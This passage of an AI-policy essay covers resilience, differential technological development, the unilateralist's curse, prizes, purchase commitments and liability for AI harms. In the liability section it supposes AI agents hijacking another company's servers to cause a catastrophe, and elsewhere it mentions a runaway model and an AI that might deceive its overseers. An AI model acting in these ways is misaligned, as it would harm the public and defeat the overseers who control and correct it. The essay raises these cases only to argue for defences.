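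It is uncertain how much more scientists can achieve with general models than with narrow tools alone. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had agents built on frontier models carry out AI research and write papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. These early results concern agents that did the research themselves. A chemist who checks a general model's suggestions may still learn a lot from it. It is hard to tell how much scientists could have achieved in 2026 with only narrow tools, because scientists who have both kinds of tool use both.

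Russell seems too optimistic if he means that narrow systems could replace general models throughout science. But he objects to a lack of control, not to breadth. A general model that answers chemists' questions on a sealed network, with people deciding which experiments to run, is much easier to control than an agent that works alone for days. It would also be slower, so some benefits would arrive later, but for the most part society would not have to risk a catastrophe to get cures.

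Patients may need faster clinical trials more than they need a more capable model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that trials take years however quickly AI finds a drug, and they would look for ways to speed them up, such as computer simulation. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI that cut discovery to one year would bring the drug to patients three years sooner. Cutting three years from testing would do the same, and might not require a more capable model.

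### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a mixture of defences over relying on making every model well behaved or keeping models away from bad people. They consider *resilience*, society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences. A hospital is resilient if it keeps offline backups and staff can treat patients with paper records for a week. These preparations help against a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway model, without anyone having to know in advance which will attack.

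In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species. In their 2026 essay with Bommasani, they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI's capabilities do, and that governments should use the time to reform institutions. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and those who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, for example by resisting driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

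Dependence on AI seems to be arriving before resilience. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A government could reverse the order by requiring an electricity company to show that it can run the grid without a model before it relies on one. This would also make safety standards easier to enforce, because an official could withdraw a dangerous model without causing a blackout.

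Resilience is probably neglected because spare capacity costs money every year and looks wasteful until a disaster happens. Its main limitation is that it only helps if someone survives to recover. Backups and vaccine factories could stop some disasters from growing into catastrophes, but they are a poor reason to permit a system that might kill everyone.

### How the ordering can fail

Many defences also help attackers. Software that finds security holes helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. Even a pure defence can be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles that shoot down other missiles, partly because a country that felt protected might be tempted to strike first.

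One remedy is to control who gets a technology first. Suppose a new tool finds a security flaw that attackers need 10 days to exploit and defenders need 30 days to repair. If both get the tool on the same day, computers are exposed for 20 days. If defenders get it 20 days earlier, they finish in time. This works only if nobody leaks the tool and people install the repairs.

Planners also misjudge technologies. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines a technology, as with nuclear weapons, or when the technology improves gradually. He also says the approach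 works poorly for general-purpose technologies, which is a serious problem for applying it to AI.

In his original 2002 essay on differential technological development, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology. Many people who now cite the principle want to slow superintelligence down. Both sides can apply the principle correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, because it can't settle how dangerous superintelligence is or how much it would help.

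It can still help in choosing defences. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but less often about what would make it safer. For example, cryptographers are replacing codes that future quantum computers could break, without having to decide whether quantum computers are a good idea.

Safety research may make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped develop a method that has people compare a model's answers, then trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. The method helped make ChatGPT a success, and ChatGPT intensified competition between AI companies. Suppose each year of research before a powerful system arrives reduces the risk by one percentage point.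 A method that reduces the risk by two more points is worth having if it makes the system arrive one year sooner, but not if the system arrives three years sooner.

Funders can favour work that adds little to a model's abilities, such as containment and monitoring. But a method that also improves the product has a big advantage because companies will use it. In the 1960s the American government ordered code locks for its nuclear weapons. Officers resented them, and Sandberg notes that they may have set the codes to all zeros.

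Finally, some developers will ignore any agreed order, either because they are racing rivals or by honest mistake. If ten laboratories decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Sandberg points out that independent decisions also make it more likely that defences get built. If ten funders each have only a 30% chance of recognising a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 97%. The vaccine then protects people from a virus even if whoever made the virus ignored every rule.

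This is a good reason to expect more from speeding up defences than from asking everyone to hold back. However, millions of people may have to be willing to use a defence, even if it takes only one willing funder to invent it. Many defences, such as seat belts, became standard only after a great many people had died.

### Tools that need less foresight

Officials who can't tell which invention will work can sometimes describe the result they want and offer a prize for it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Many astronomers expected the answer to come from the Moon and stars, but John Harrison, a carpenter by training, built a clock that was accurate enough. He then argued with the judges for years about whether he had won. Judges could fairly easily decide who had won a prize for software that withstands a year of attacks, but not one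 for an AI that would never deceive its overseers, because nobody has a test for that.

A government can also promise to buy a product. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that the programme had saved about 700,000 lives. The vaccines were already late in development, so the promise probably did more to get factories built than to encourage new inventions. Ordinary purchases can help too. In the 1980s the American government ordered about 5,000 cars with airbags for its staff, when very few new cars had them. It could similarly buy only AI that keeps complete records and that staff can reliably shut down.

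Buterin describes schemes that fund free software and other unprofitable defences by paying people after their work has proved useful. Judges then don't have to predict which work will be useful, though he admits that they may favour their friends.

Liability needs little foresight because the law doesn't have to name the dangerous technology. Buterin contrasts it with SB 1047, a failed California bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, he says, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $6 million. He would make users liable, since they decide what an AI does, and also the companies that build or run it, which can better afford to pay.

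He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. Under this rule, if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to cause a catastrophe, Hugging Face could have had to pay for the damage. The rule would give every owner of a data centre or laboratory a reason to improve security, though it seems harsh on the victim of a break-in. A court could soften it by excusing owners who had taken reasonable precautions.

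Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, but liability wouldn't cover them, because governments usually exempt them from safety rules. Purchasing rules might work better, since armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, but a government would have to impose those rules on itself.
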